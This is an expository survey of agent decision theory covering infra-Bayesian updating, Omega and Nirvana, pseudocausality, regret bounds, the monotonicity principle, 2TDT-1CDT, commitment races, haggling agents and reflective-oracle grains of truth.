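In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set that M assigns to the agent's action, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. If regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee that any true model offers.

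An agent can plan against an imaginary adversary, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, and still do well in an environment that is not hostile, provided its hypothesis class is rich enough. Several models can be true at once, and the agent must have low regret against each of them. Suppose the chance of rain never exceeds 20%, and the walker's class contains the model "between 10% and 20%" as well as the wider interval. Under the narrower model, leaving the umbrella guarantees 8, so a walker with low regret must eventually average at least 8, even though the wider interval is also true. If the wider interval were her only model, she would carry the umbrella for ever, however dry the weather.

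### Updating without abandoning the plan

Lim and Park found that an agent that guards against the worst of several priors will not, in general, want to keep to its original plan after an observation. Infra-Bayesianism therefore needs a different way to update. Diffractor and Vanessa explain it with an example in which the agent sees how a fair coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

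| If heads, say | If tails, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent simply conditions both environments on heads, either answer could pay 1 or 0. Both answers then have a guaranteed payoff of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

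An infra-Bayesian agent also remembers what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts added, saying "heads" gives 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" has the better worst case, as it did before the toss.

Each member of the set therefore needs a constant b alongside its probability measure μ and a scale factor λ. Aryal and colleagues write the update on an event L, for a payoff g, as

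(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps only the histories in which L happened. The second adds a constant, the expected payoff of the histories that L rules out. A final step rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, this constant is the same for every option and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With several members, payoffs in branches that did not happen can affect what the agent does now.

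### Omega as a set of environments

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's past actions, whereas Omega responds to the agent's policy. Diffractor and Vanessa represent Omega with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy Omega might have predicted. Each environment has a fixed prediction and behaves as Omega would after making it.

This set is not enough by itself. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case would always be the environment in which Omega predicted two-boxing. The opaque box would be empty whatever the agent did, so the agent would take both boxes. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore add a rule that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction goes to "Nirvana", where it receives the highest possible reward. An environment with a false prediction is then not the worst case, so the environment with the correct prediction determines the value of the policy.

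Counterfactual mugging has two environments. Omega asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Suppose Nirvana is worth $10,000, the best outcome in the game.

| Policy on tails | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 | ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,000 (Nirvana) = $5,000 | $4,950 |
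| Refuse | ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $10,000 (Nirvana) = $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

The guaranteed values equal those that UDT assigns to the two policies, so the agent plans to pay. It keeps to this plan after the coin lands tails. The environment with the prediction "pay" now carries a constant of $5,000 from the heads branch, and the other carries $0. Paying therefore still guarantees $4,950, and refusing guarantees $0.

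A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked how this differs from EDT with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong. The two give the same answer in Newcomb's problem but different answers in counterfactual mugging, because an EDT agent conditions on tails, ignores the heads branch and refuses to pay.

The reward in Nirvana can be infinite or finite. Diffractor and Vanessa expected the infinite version to capture every problem of choosing a policy, though with "some mathematical ugliness". The infinite version also fails for agents that randomize, because they have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, and so of reaching Nirvana, in every environment. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat a random choice as a request to a random-number generator in the environment, which may be biased or open to inspection. The finite version covers fewer problems but fits learning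 theory better. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* does not use Nirvana. It measures losses instead of rewards and lets probabilities add up to less than one, so a branch that contradicts the prediction has zero probability and adds no loss.

One could object that the modeller puts the answer in by hand, declaring some branches harmless and then ignoring them. This is largely true for a single game, since anyone who can write down how Omega responds to each policy can work out the best policy directly. Appel later wrote that the device had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics in its most elegant form, but that doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that the device puts Omega into the same form as any other hypothesis, so a learning agent can consider Omega alongside models of ordinary environments.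 The device also avoids part of the trouble with logical counterfactuals. The agent does not need to know what would have happened if a correct prediction had been false, because that branch has no bearing on its choice.

### Kosoy's 2019 verdict

In 2019 Kosoy thought that a learning agent could solve counterfactual mugging only if it could commit itself before each toss, because none of the agent's models could represent Omega's rule. The set of environments above does represent it, so this conclusion no longer holds for the repeated game.

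Suppose this set is one of the agent's hypotheses and the agent never pays. Its observations never refute the hypothesis, under which an agent that pays is guaranteed an average of $4,950 a day. The agent earns nothing, so its regret grows by $4,950 a day. An agent with low regret must therefore pay almost every time Omega asks, with the share of refusals shrinking toward zero.

The agent still cannot tell Omega from a patron who rewards past payments, but it no longer needs to, because paying does well under both hypotheses. The new result does not help an agent that meets Omega once and has no reason to expect another meeting. That agent's choice still depends on its initial prior.

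### Where the theory agrees with UDT

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes the resulting behaviour as "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory. The exceptions are problems that fail a condition called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal whenever everything that can happen to an agent following π is consistent with π*. In such a problem, no agent does worse than π* merely because of what it would do in events that have probability zero under its own policy.

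*Formalizing Newcombian Problems* proves that, in repeated games that meet this condition, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model become optimal for the original problem as the agent's discount factor approaches one. The losses also converge to the same value. If the agent must learn which game it is in, its hypothesis class must also contain the right model.

| Problem | Best policy by the prior | Does the infra-Bayesian agent follow it? |
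|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, where Omega predicts the choice at an empty box | Leave the small box if the large one is empty, take both if it is full | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, where a perfect Omega predicts the choice at a full box | Leave the small box if the large one is full | Not necessarily |
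| The same, but Omega sometimes fills the box for a two-boxer | Leave the small box if the large one is full | Yes, over enough rounds |

The fifth problem is the earlier transparent Newcomb problem, now with a perfect predictor. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large box empty and takes the $1,000. The best policy also takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty, so the two policies differ only when it is full. The two-boxer never sees a full box, yet it earns $1,000 while the best policy earns $1,000,000, so the problem is not pseudocausal.

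The failure shows up in the worst case. An agent that would leave the small box if the large one were full may be in an environment where Omega predicted that it would take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes $1,000 and never gets a chance to contradict the prediction. Its policy guarantees only $1,000, the same as always taking both boxes, so the theory gives it no reason to prefer either policy.

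In the fourth problem, Omega leaves the large box empty if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. Such an agent sees the empty box and chooses differently from the best policy, so the condition holds. MacAskill's Bomb has the same structure. An agent that would take Right on seeing the bomb sees it and takes Right, so an infra-Bayesian agent adopts the policy of taking Left, as a UDT agent does.

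A small error rate restores the updateless answer in the fifth problem, but slowly. Suppose Omega mistakenly fills the large box for a two-boxer 1% of the time and makes no other mistakes. An agent that would leave the small box now has a 1% chance per round of contradicting a false prediction, and any contradiction removes the whole history from the worst case. The guaranteed average per round is then:

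| Rounds | Leave the small box at a full box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $997,000 | $11,000 |

A false prediction can last for about 100 rounds, which is one divided by the error rate. If Omega made this mistake once in a million rounds, the agent would need a horizon of many millions of rounds before its guarantee came close to $1,000,000. An agent with a shorter horizon has almost as much trouble with a nearly perfect Omega as with a perfect one.

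Kosoy leans towards accepting the failure and requiring fair problems to be pseudocausal, even if that means giving up some reflective consistency. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should drop the hypothesis rather than keep following the policy that was best under it, because otherwise it could not learn. This is a good reason not to demand the updateless choice from an agent that was sure it would never see a full box, but it is less convincing for an agent that leaves the small box, since that agent sees a full box every day.

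An agent could learn this problem by trying one whole policy per round. It would soon find that leaving the small box when the large box is full earns $1,000,000. But this kind of trial and error is infeasible when there are many policies, and the ten-step agent with two observations and two actions had about 10^308.

### Regret bounds and a market of models

Appel and Kosoy (2025) study which classes of infra-Bayesian models an agent can learn, and how fast. One part of their algorithm forecasts what will follow each action, and another uses the forecast to choose an action.

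The second part uses a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent may have to give up because it cannot yet tell some of its models from its current forecast. If the coefficient is large, the agent cannot both earn well now and learn which model is true. In the infra-Bayesian version, a forecast agrees with a model if it lies anywhere inside the model's set. Write dec(ε) for the coefficient when models within a distance of about ε from the forecast count as hard to distinguish. With a failure probability δ, the regret is at most

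2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the forecasts over T rounds, and α limits how much they overestimate the agent's reward. The error and the overestimate can differ. Suppose that under a model an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9. The forecast is fully consistent with the model but overestimates the reward by 0.1.

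To keep both quantities small, Appel and Kosoy make forecasts with an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecast lies outside its set. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits if the market's forecast of reward is too high. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting, because it would eventually have more than the total wealth, so the forecasts cannot stay wrong in a way that a bettor could exploit. The error in a single round can be as high as 1. With a million models, there is a 99% chance that the total error stays below about 20, however many rounds there are.

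The idea comes partly from logical induction, but these bounds hold for any given number of rounds, not just in the long run. Unlike the traders in logical induction, the bettors here have models of observations and do not trade in mathematical statements, so the result does not show how an agent should treat the trillionth digit of π, or at what stage of its reasoning it should choose a policy.

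For one standard class of problems, in which the agent moves between a finite number of states over repeated episodes, the new regret bound grows as the square root of T, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T to the power two thirds. Over a million episodes this is a tenfold improvement, ignoring other factors. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. It is not tight, but together the two bounds determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows as T to a power less than one.

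None of this yields a practical algorithm. Appel and Kosoy say that their method is computationally inefficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the square-root bound in the episodic problem. Neither of the two classes they work out in detail contains a predictor, but their general framework can include an Omega that reads policies, because it lets a single "action" be a whole policy for an episode.

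### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores a hypothesis as a finite list of measures with their constants, keeping only the corners of the set because the worst case always lies at a corner. In each round it computes the worst-case value of each policy in a grid, follows the best policy and updates every item on the list. When the list has one item, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

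In one experiment, the agent knows only that the first of two arms pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had paid better for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of the two probabilities, some of which choose the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second, so the experiment provides little evidence about Bayesian agents in general.

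In a second, more informative experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always take the action with the highest expected value.

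| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior suffers. But the charge of undue pessimism is fair in mostly safe worlds, where the agent's median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with a good prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per round, so this regret is equivalent to playing the worse arm for 99 rounds.

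The Bayesian's prior also has to be very wrong to lead to disaster. The reported figures imply that pulling the dangerous arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian that knew which arm was which would avoid the dangerous one as soon as it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%. So the experiment is evidence against overconfident priors more than against priors in general. The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on a choice of prior. Its designers gave it probabilities for some questions and none for others, and that decision determined how it behaved.

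In Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent switched to one-boxing at a predictor accuracy of 55%, which is the correct threshold. They also note that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds, so the bounds do not establish the kind of learning that Appel and Kosoy's theory predicts.

### Physicalism and the monotonicity problem

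All these agents treat themselves as separate from the world they are learning about. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this boundary. A hypothesis becomes a joint belief about the physical world and what programs output. The agent applies a construction called the bridge transform to this belief to work out which computations the universe runs. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the universe runs 7 × 9 if some physical fact, such as what a calculator displays, depends on the answer. The agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's source code.

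UDT compares policies by supposing that the agent's code follows a given policy on every possible input. Kosoy and Appel reject this approach because it would make the agent responsible for copies with fake memories, and an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. Their agent is responsible for its action after a given history only if the universe really runs it through that history. They call this definition tentative.

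The change affects which predictor problems the agent solves. According to Kosoy, a physicalist agent would one-box in a repeated transparent Newcomb problem, even with a perfect predictor. But it can still choose differently from a UDT agent. Suppose an agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box after either button. A UDT agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might not, because it may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as a different agent whose choice it can't predict.

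The theory's most troubling feature is the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never consider it worse for the universe to run more computations. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a certain program, but it can never rule a program out, since a closer look at the physics might reveal it. If the agent wants a program that simulates suffering not to run, the worst case includes that program whatever the agent does, so the agent acts as if it did not mind. It therefore treats the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent treats its own death the same way. The agent can never regard an extra, disconnected world as a change for the worse, however miserable its inhabitants, whereas most people think that some lives are worse than no life at all.

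Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. A theory of human values would then have to describe agents that see themselves as separate from a physical universe.
2. The formalism is wrong. One could keep only those possibilities in which the universe runs no more than it has to, but they expected this to interfere with learning.
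3. No agent can be certain what follows its own death, so it always gives some probability to an afterlife. A preference for death over a terrible life could then be a belief about what comes next.
4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

They also argue that an AI with this flaw might still serve people fairly well. It would go wrong mainly when its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, or when it could create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary decisions, but a mistake in one of these exceptional cases could be worse than any other.

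*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the trouble follows from planning for the worst case in general and is not specific to physicalism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops the second response. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the evidence allows, then adds back just enough others to keep the hypothesis consistent. An agent that uses it can prefer that a program not run. The post proves that the transform always produces a valid hypothesis about computations, and that applying it a second time changes nothing. Kosoy and Appel originally worried that an agent of this kind might be unable to learn, and neither property guarantees that it can.

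## Three-player prisoner's dilemma and commitment races

In most of the problems so far, the other party was a predictor that followed a fixed rule. But an agent with its own goals may predict another agent in order to exploit it. Dai gave an early example in August 2009, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Yudkowsky held that timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, is reflectively consistent in problems where the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm only through its decision.

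Dai's counterexample is called 2TDT-1CDT, and it works the same way for UDT. Two updateless AIs and one CDT agent have unrelated goals. Omega picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All three know who is in the group, but neither player can tell which of the other two it is facing.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

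An updateless player has an even chance of facing the other updateless AI, which will make the same choice, or the CDT agent, which will defect. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Defecting yields 1, because then all three players defect. The updateless agents therefore cooperate and average 2, while the CDT agent defects, always meets a cooperator and gets 5.

If the CDT agent rewrote itself as an updateless agent before the game, all three would cooperate and it would get only 4, so it prefers to stay as it is. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent here has no good reason, by its own standards, to change its decision procedure. In Dai's original version, the reader designs the third AI, and the other two can see its code but cannot modify themselves. Even a designer who follows TDT would then submit a CDT agent.

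This undercuts a main argument for UDT, which is that agents with other decision theories would want to abandon them. Agents often don't know how a stranger makes decisions, so the case is less contrived than an Omega that punishes updateless agents just for being updateless. It does less damage to the claim that updateless agents would want to stay updateless. If both updateless agents could edit their code, each would expect the other to make the same edit, and switching to CDT would reduce their average payoff from 2 to 1.

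The CDT agent's advantage also holds in a large population. If a share p of the agents are updateless, they average 4p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate as long as p is above one quarter. A CDT agent then averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 more than the updateless agents get. If agents multiply in proportion to their payoffs, the CDT agents' share grows until the updateless agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 1.

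### Why the odd one out gains

Some of the advantage comes from being in a small minority, and it appears even when no agent uses CDT. Suppose every agent is updateless, but 99% of them live in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. If each group decides as a unit and cares only about its own members, the blue agents cooperate, because they nearly always meet each other. The red agents defect and average 4.96, while the blue agents average 3.96.

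But updateless agents would behave this way only if their prior already included their colour. An agent that learns its colour on waking compares policies as it would have before learning it. Cooperating in both rooms averages 4, and defecting when red averages about 3.97, so it cooperates in a red room too. Dai also pointed out that the situation isn't symmetrical, because if one updateless agent joins two CDT agents, all three defect and the updateless agent gains nothing from being in the minority.

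Another reply is that the CDT agent benefits from a correlation that it doesn't share. The others cooperate in the hope of meeting someone whose choice mirrors their own, which the CDT agent's does not. On this view, its success is no more an argument against cooperating than the success of a cheat who knows he won't be caught is an argument against honesty. Dai answered that the CDT agent deceives nobody, since everyone has accurate probabilities. An updateless agent also can't easily acquire the same advantage. If it decided to break the correlation by acting on random noise, every agent with similar code would decide to do the same. Yudkowsky suggested that a lack of correlation with others might be a kind of resource, which an agent can preserve but not create.

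Defenders of UDT can also accept that CDT is more stable under evolution when agents can't see how others decide, because an updateless agent maximizes its utility, not its number of descendants. If it cared enough about the long run, it could defect from the start, accepting a payoff of 1 instead of 2 so that CDT agents also get only 1. These points explain the CDT agent's success but give it no reason to change.

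Letting two players read each other's code solves the problem, because updateless agents can then defect against CDT agents and cooperate with each other. This may not work with three players. Suppose each player either keeps 2 for itself or gives 3 to each of the others.

| Group | Each updateless agent gets | Each CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three updateless | 6 | – |
| Two updateless, one CDT | 3 | 8 |
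| One updateless, two CDT | 2 | 2 |
| Three CDT | – | 2 |

In the second row, the updateless agents can see the free rider and still cooperate, because 3 is better than the 2 they would get by both defecting. If groups form at random and agents multiply according to their payoffs, the population settles at half updateless and half CDT. Everyone then averages 3.5, compared with 6 in a wholly updateless population. A cruder program that cooperates only when both of the others run the same program does better than either. When a single outsider joins two of its kind, they each get 2 instead of 3, but the outsider gets 2 instead of 8.

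In reply to Dai, Yudkowsky considered a similar policy, in which the two TDT agents defect whenever the third player is a CDT agent. The designer of the third player would then get 1 for submitting a CDT agent and 4 for submitting a TDT agent. But once the designer has submitted a CDT agent, carrying out the threat leaves the TDT agents with 1 instead of 2. A designer who had already resolved to ignore threats might therefore submit a CDT agent anyway, and if the CDT agent arose by random mutation, the threat deters nobody. The outcome depends on who commits first, which Yudkowsky listed as an open problem.

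### Chicken and early commitments

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −10 |
| Go straight | 10 | −100 |

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins 10, because the other driver can then only choose between −10 and −100. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, which leads to a commitment race.

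Whether one player moves before another depends on what each knows, not on when they act. Dai proposed that if A can simulate B, but B can't simulate A, then B in effect moves first, because A has to treat B's choice as given. In Chicken, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, the stronger reasoner is then worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, though, it is much better to be the player who can predict the other.

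Racing also pushes agents to decide while they know little. Let c be the probability that the other driver is about to throw out the wheel. Throwing out one's own wheel has an expected payoff of 10(1 − c) − 100c, and keeping it has an expected payoff of −10c, assuming that both drivers swerve if both keep their wheels. Throwing it out is therefore better when c is below 10%. More thought would improve the estimate of c, but a driver who stops to think may find that the other has already acted. If both quickly guess that c is 5%, both throw out their wheels and crash. If they had thought longer, each might have noticed that the other was reasoning the same way, so that c was close to one.

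Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that picks its policy early in its reasoning, as in Demski's scheme for logical inductors, commits to how it will treat opponents it has hardly thought about.

Commitments can end in disaster even when they are not aggressive. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying by different standards of fair division. Suppose they must divide 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, their demands total 117, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

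Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they may not be among AIs, because an AI could commit itself just by altering its code, and others could more easily believe the commitment. A person can usually get out of a rash vow. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that there had been no way to make the resolution binding. Still, Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

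*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that agents that commit themselves before they can think are either as stupid as rocks, and so have no bargaining power, or were made by more intelligent beings, with whom one can bargain instead. This is a good reply to the case of an actual rock with "straight" painted on it, but it doesn't help if two sets of intelligent designers have each committed themselves too early.

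Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who give conditions under which each agent would want to adopt such a change and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In Chicken, this would mean losing at most 10 instead of 100. But the agenda aims to relax or better understand the assumptions behind the result. It is also unclear when an agent should commit to such a scheme, and if it waits too long, the opportunity may have passed.

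### Soto's trade-off

Soto argues that this difficulty is inherent in updatelessness. An agent gains by letting its actions depend on what it learns, because it can then respond correctly to its circumstances. But others who foresee this dependence can exploit it. Suppose an agent may meet either a stubborn driver, who always goes straight, or a reader, a driver who examines the agent's policy first and makes the best response to it.

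| Policy | Against a stubborn driver | Against a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve if the other is committed to going straight | −10 | −10 |
| Go straight whatever happens | −100 | 10 |

Ideally, an agent would swerve only for drivers who were stubborn all along. But a reader that sees the agent give way to committed drivers will commit to going straight, so the first policy loses 10 in both columns. If s is the prior probability of a stubborn driver, going straight is better when 10 − 110s > −10, or when s is below about 18%.

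Two updateless agents with s at 10% will therefore both go straight and crash. Each may see well before the collision that the other is not going to swerve, but it will still go straight because it adopted a policy of ignoring this information. If both had started with s at 30%, they would both have been willing to give way. UDT specifies how each agent should act on its prior, but it doesn't ensure that their priors lead to compatible policies.

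Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent never has to fear information, because it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees but adds that the agent has to choose that response from its prior, and a bad choice can prevent it from ever reconsidering.

Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to find ways to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough, because the task gets harder as the other players get smarter. A good enough Go program can easily beat a human, but not a copy of itself. More intelligence helps agents design reliable agreements, but it also helps each of them look for a slightly larger share.

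A commenter proposed that an agent facing a committed driver should go straight just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With these payoffs, that is a little more than one time in eleven. The bully then averages less than the 0 it gets when both swerve, but the agent loses about 18 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always swerving. Soto thinks remedies like this could help a great deal in practice, but they require the other driver to expect the punishment and to accept the agent's idea of a fair outcome. A driver who disagrees about what is fair might punish the agent in return.

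Updatelessness is not to blame for all of these problems, since an agent that always responds to what it sees will swerve in a game of Chicken whenever its opponent commits to driving straight. Another commenter concluded that people want something from decision theory that is possible only with one player, and that game theory limits what is possible with more.

### Kosoy's haggling agents

In 2023 Dai cited 2TDT-1CDT as one of several reasons to think that UDT might have been a wrong turn. Kosoy disagreed and sketched infra-Bayesian haggling, a way learning agents could arrive at cooperation. An infra-Bayesian agent, which judges its options by their worst case, begins with its most optimistic hypotheses, the ones under which it could guarantee itself the most. If these fail, it tries less optimistic ones. When several such agents play together repeatedly, each starts by demanding its best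 possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand. As soon as some coalition can guarantee all its members what they demand, those members fix their strategies, and the rest keep lowering their demands.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, both agents start by demanding 5. If they lower their demands at the same speed, they settle on mutual cooperation when both demand 4. If one lowers its demand more slowly, they might reach compatible demands when the slower agent demands 4.5 and the other demands 2. They can achieve these payoffs by cooperating in half the rounds and letting the slower agent exploit the other in the rest.

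The same process can reproduce 2TDT-1CDT. If all three agents have the same prior, they cooperate and get 4 each. If the third lowers its demand very slowly, the other two may lower theirs to 2, the payoff they can guarantee by cooperating, whatever the third does. They then cooperate, while the third defects and gets 5. Kosoy's answer to Dai's puzzle is that a CDT agent could become this kind of slow haggler without losing anything.

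Kosoy originally claimed in the sketch that haggling agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. Kosoy corrected this almost at once, writing that it isn't always so, that some of the earlier claims were wrong, and that the idea was still half-baked. The revised account assumes that the agents already know the rules of the game or learn them much faster than they learn about each other. Kosoy could not say what happens when a haggler plays Chicken against a CDT agent.

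Dai thought the account of 2TDT-1CDT plausible if the mathematics worked out, but asked how an agent should choose its prior, since the prior affects how quickly the agent lowers its demands. It would be unsatisfying if the choice were arbitrary. Kosoy replied that no prior or decision theory can be best everywhere. In Chicken, every sane agent swerves for a rock that always goes straight. If one ideal theory settled every game, two agents using it would have to share the outcome equally, and the rock would do better than either. For AI alignment, Kosoy suggested learning the user's prior and combining it with some natural measure of simplicity.

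This is a reasonable defence of subjective priors, but it doesn't remove the commitment race. An agent that lowers its demands slowly gets a better deal against one that lowers them quickly, so designers have a reason to build slow ones, and two very slow hagglers may go a long time without agreeing. Kosoy described the work as unpublished, and no proof seems to have followed. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 regret bounds don't provide one, because an infra-Bayesian regret bound is not enough to make an agent haggle, as Kosoy had already noted.

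### Agents that can model each other

Haggling agents learn about opponents who are learning about them, and it is not obvious that they can all have accurate beliefs at once. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if each starts with a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means that each assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

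The difficulty is to find a class of strategies that is broad enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes can meet the second condition. Suppose players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round and defect forever after that round or after any defection. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind. But if players consider every computable strategy, their best responses are usually uncomputable, like AIXI's choices, so none of them expects opponents like itself.

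A reflective oracle, which restored realizability for self-predicting agents, avoids this. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, possibly itself, has a probability above p of producing a given output. The oracle may answer at random only if that probability is exactly p. For example, a program might query whether its own probability of outputting "heads" is above 1/2, then output "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

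*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. Each player can ask the oracle which action is better against opponents who consult the same oracle, which avoids an endless regress of players simulating each other. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time, as game theory predicts.

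Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues also cover players who know neither the rules of the game nor that other players exist. They use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while and then picking again. Over time, the probability that each plays close to a best response approaches one. Some of these strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it has come. According to *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* (2025), the work is essentially a journal version of a 2016 conference paper. It repairs the earlier treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which was not fully correct.

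The result shows that agents can model each other without contradiction, but not that they will coordinate well. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Chicken has three. In two of them one driver always gives way, and in the third each goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. The theorem doesn't determine which of these the players reach. It also describes long-run behavior, so it is of little help when drivers have already irreversibly committed to going straight.

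Its assumptions also leave out the race. Everyone consults the same oracle, so nobody gains by thinking less or deciding earlier. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for players in general, though they speculate that one might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Wyeth thought an agent playing against its own copies would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not yet studied one.

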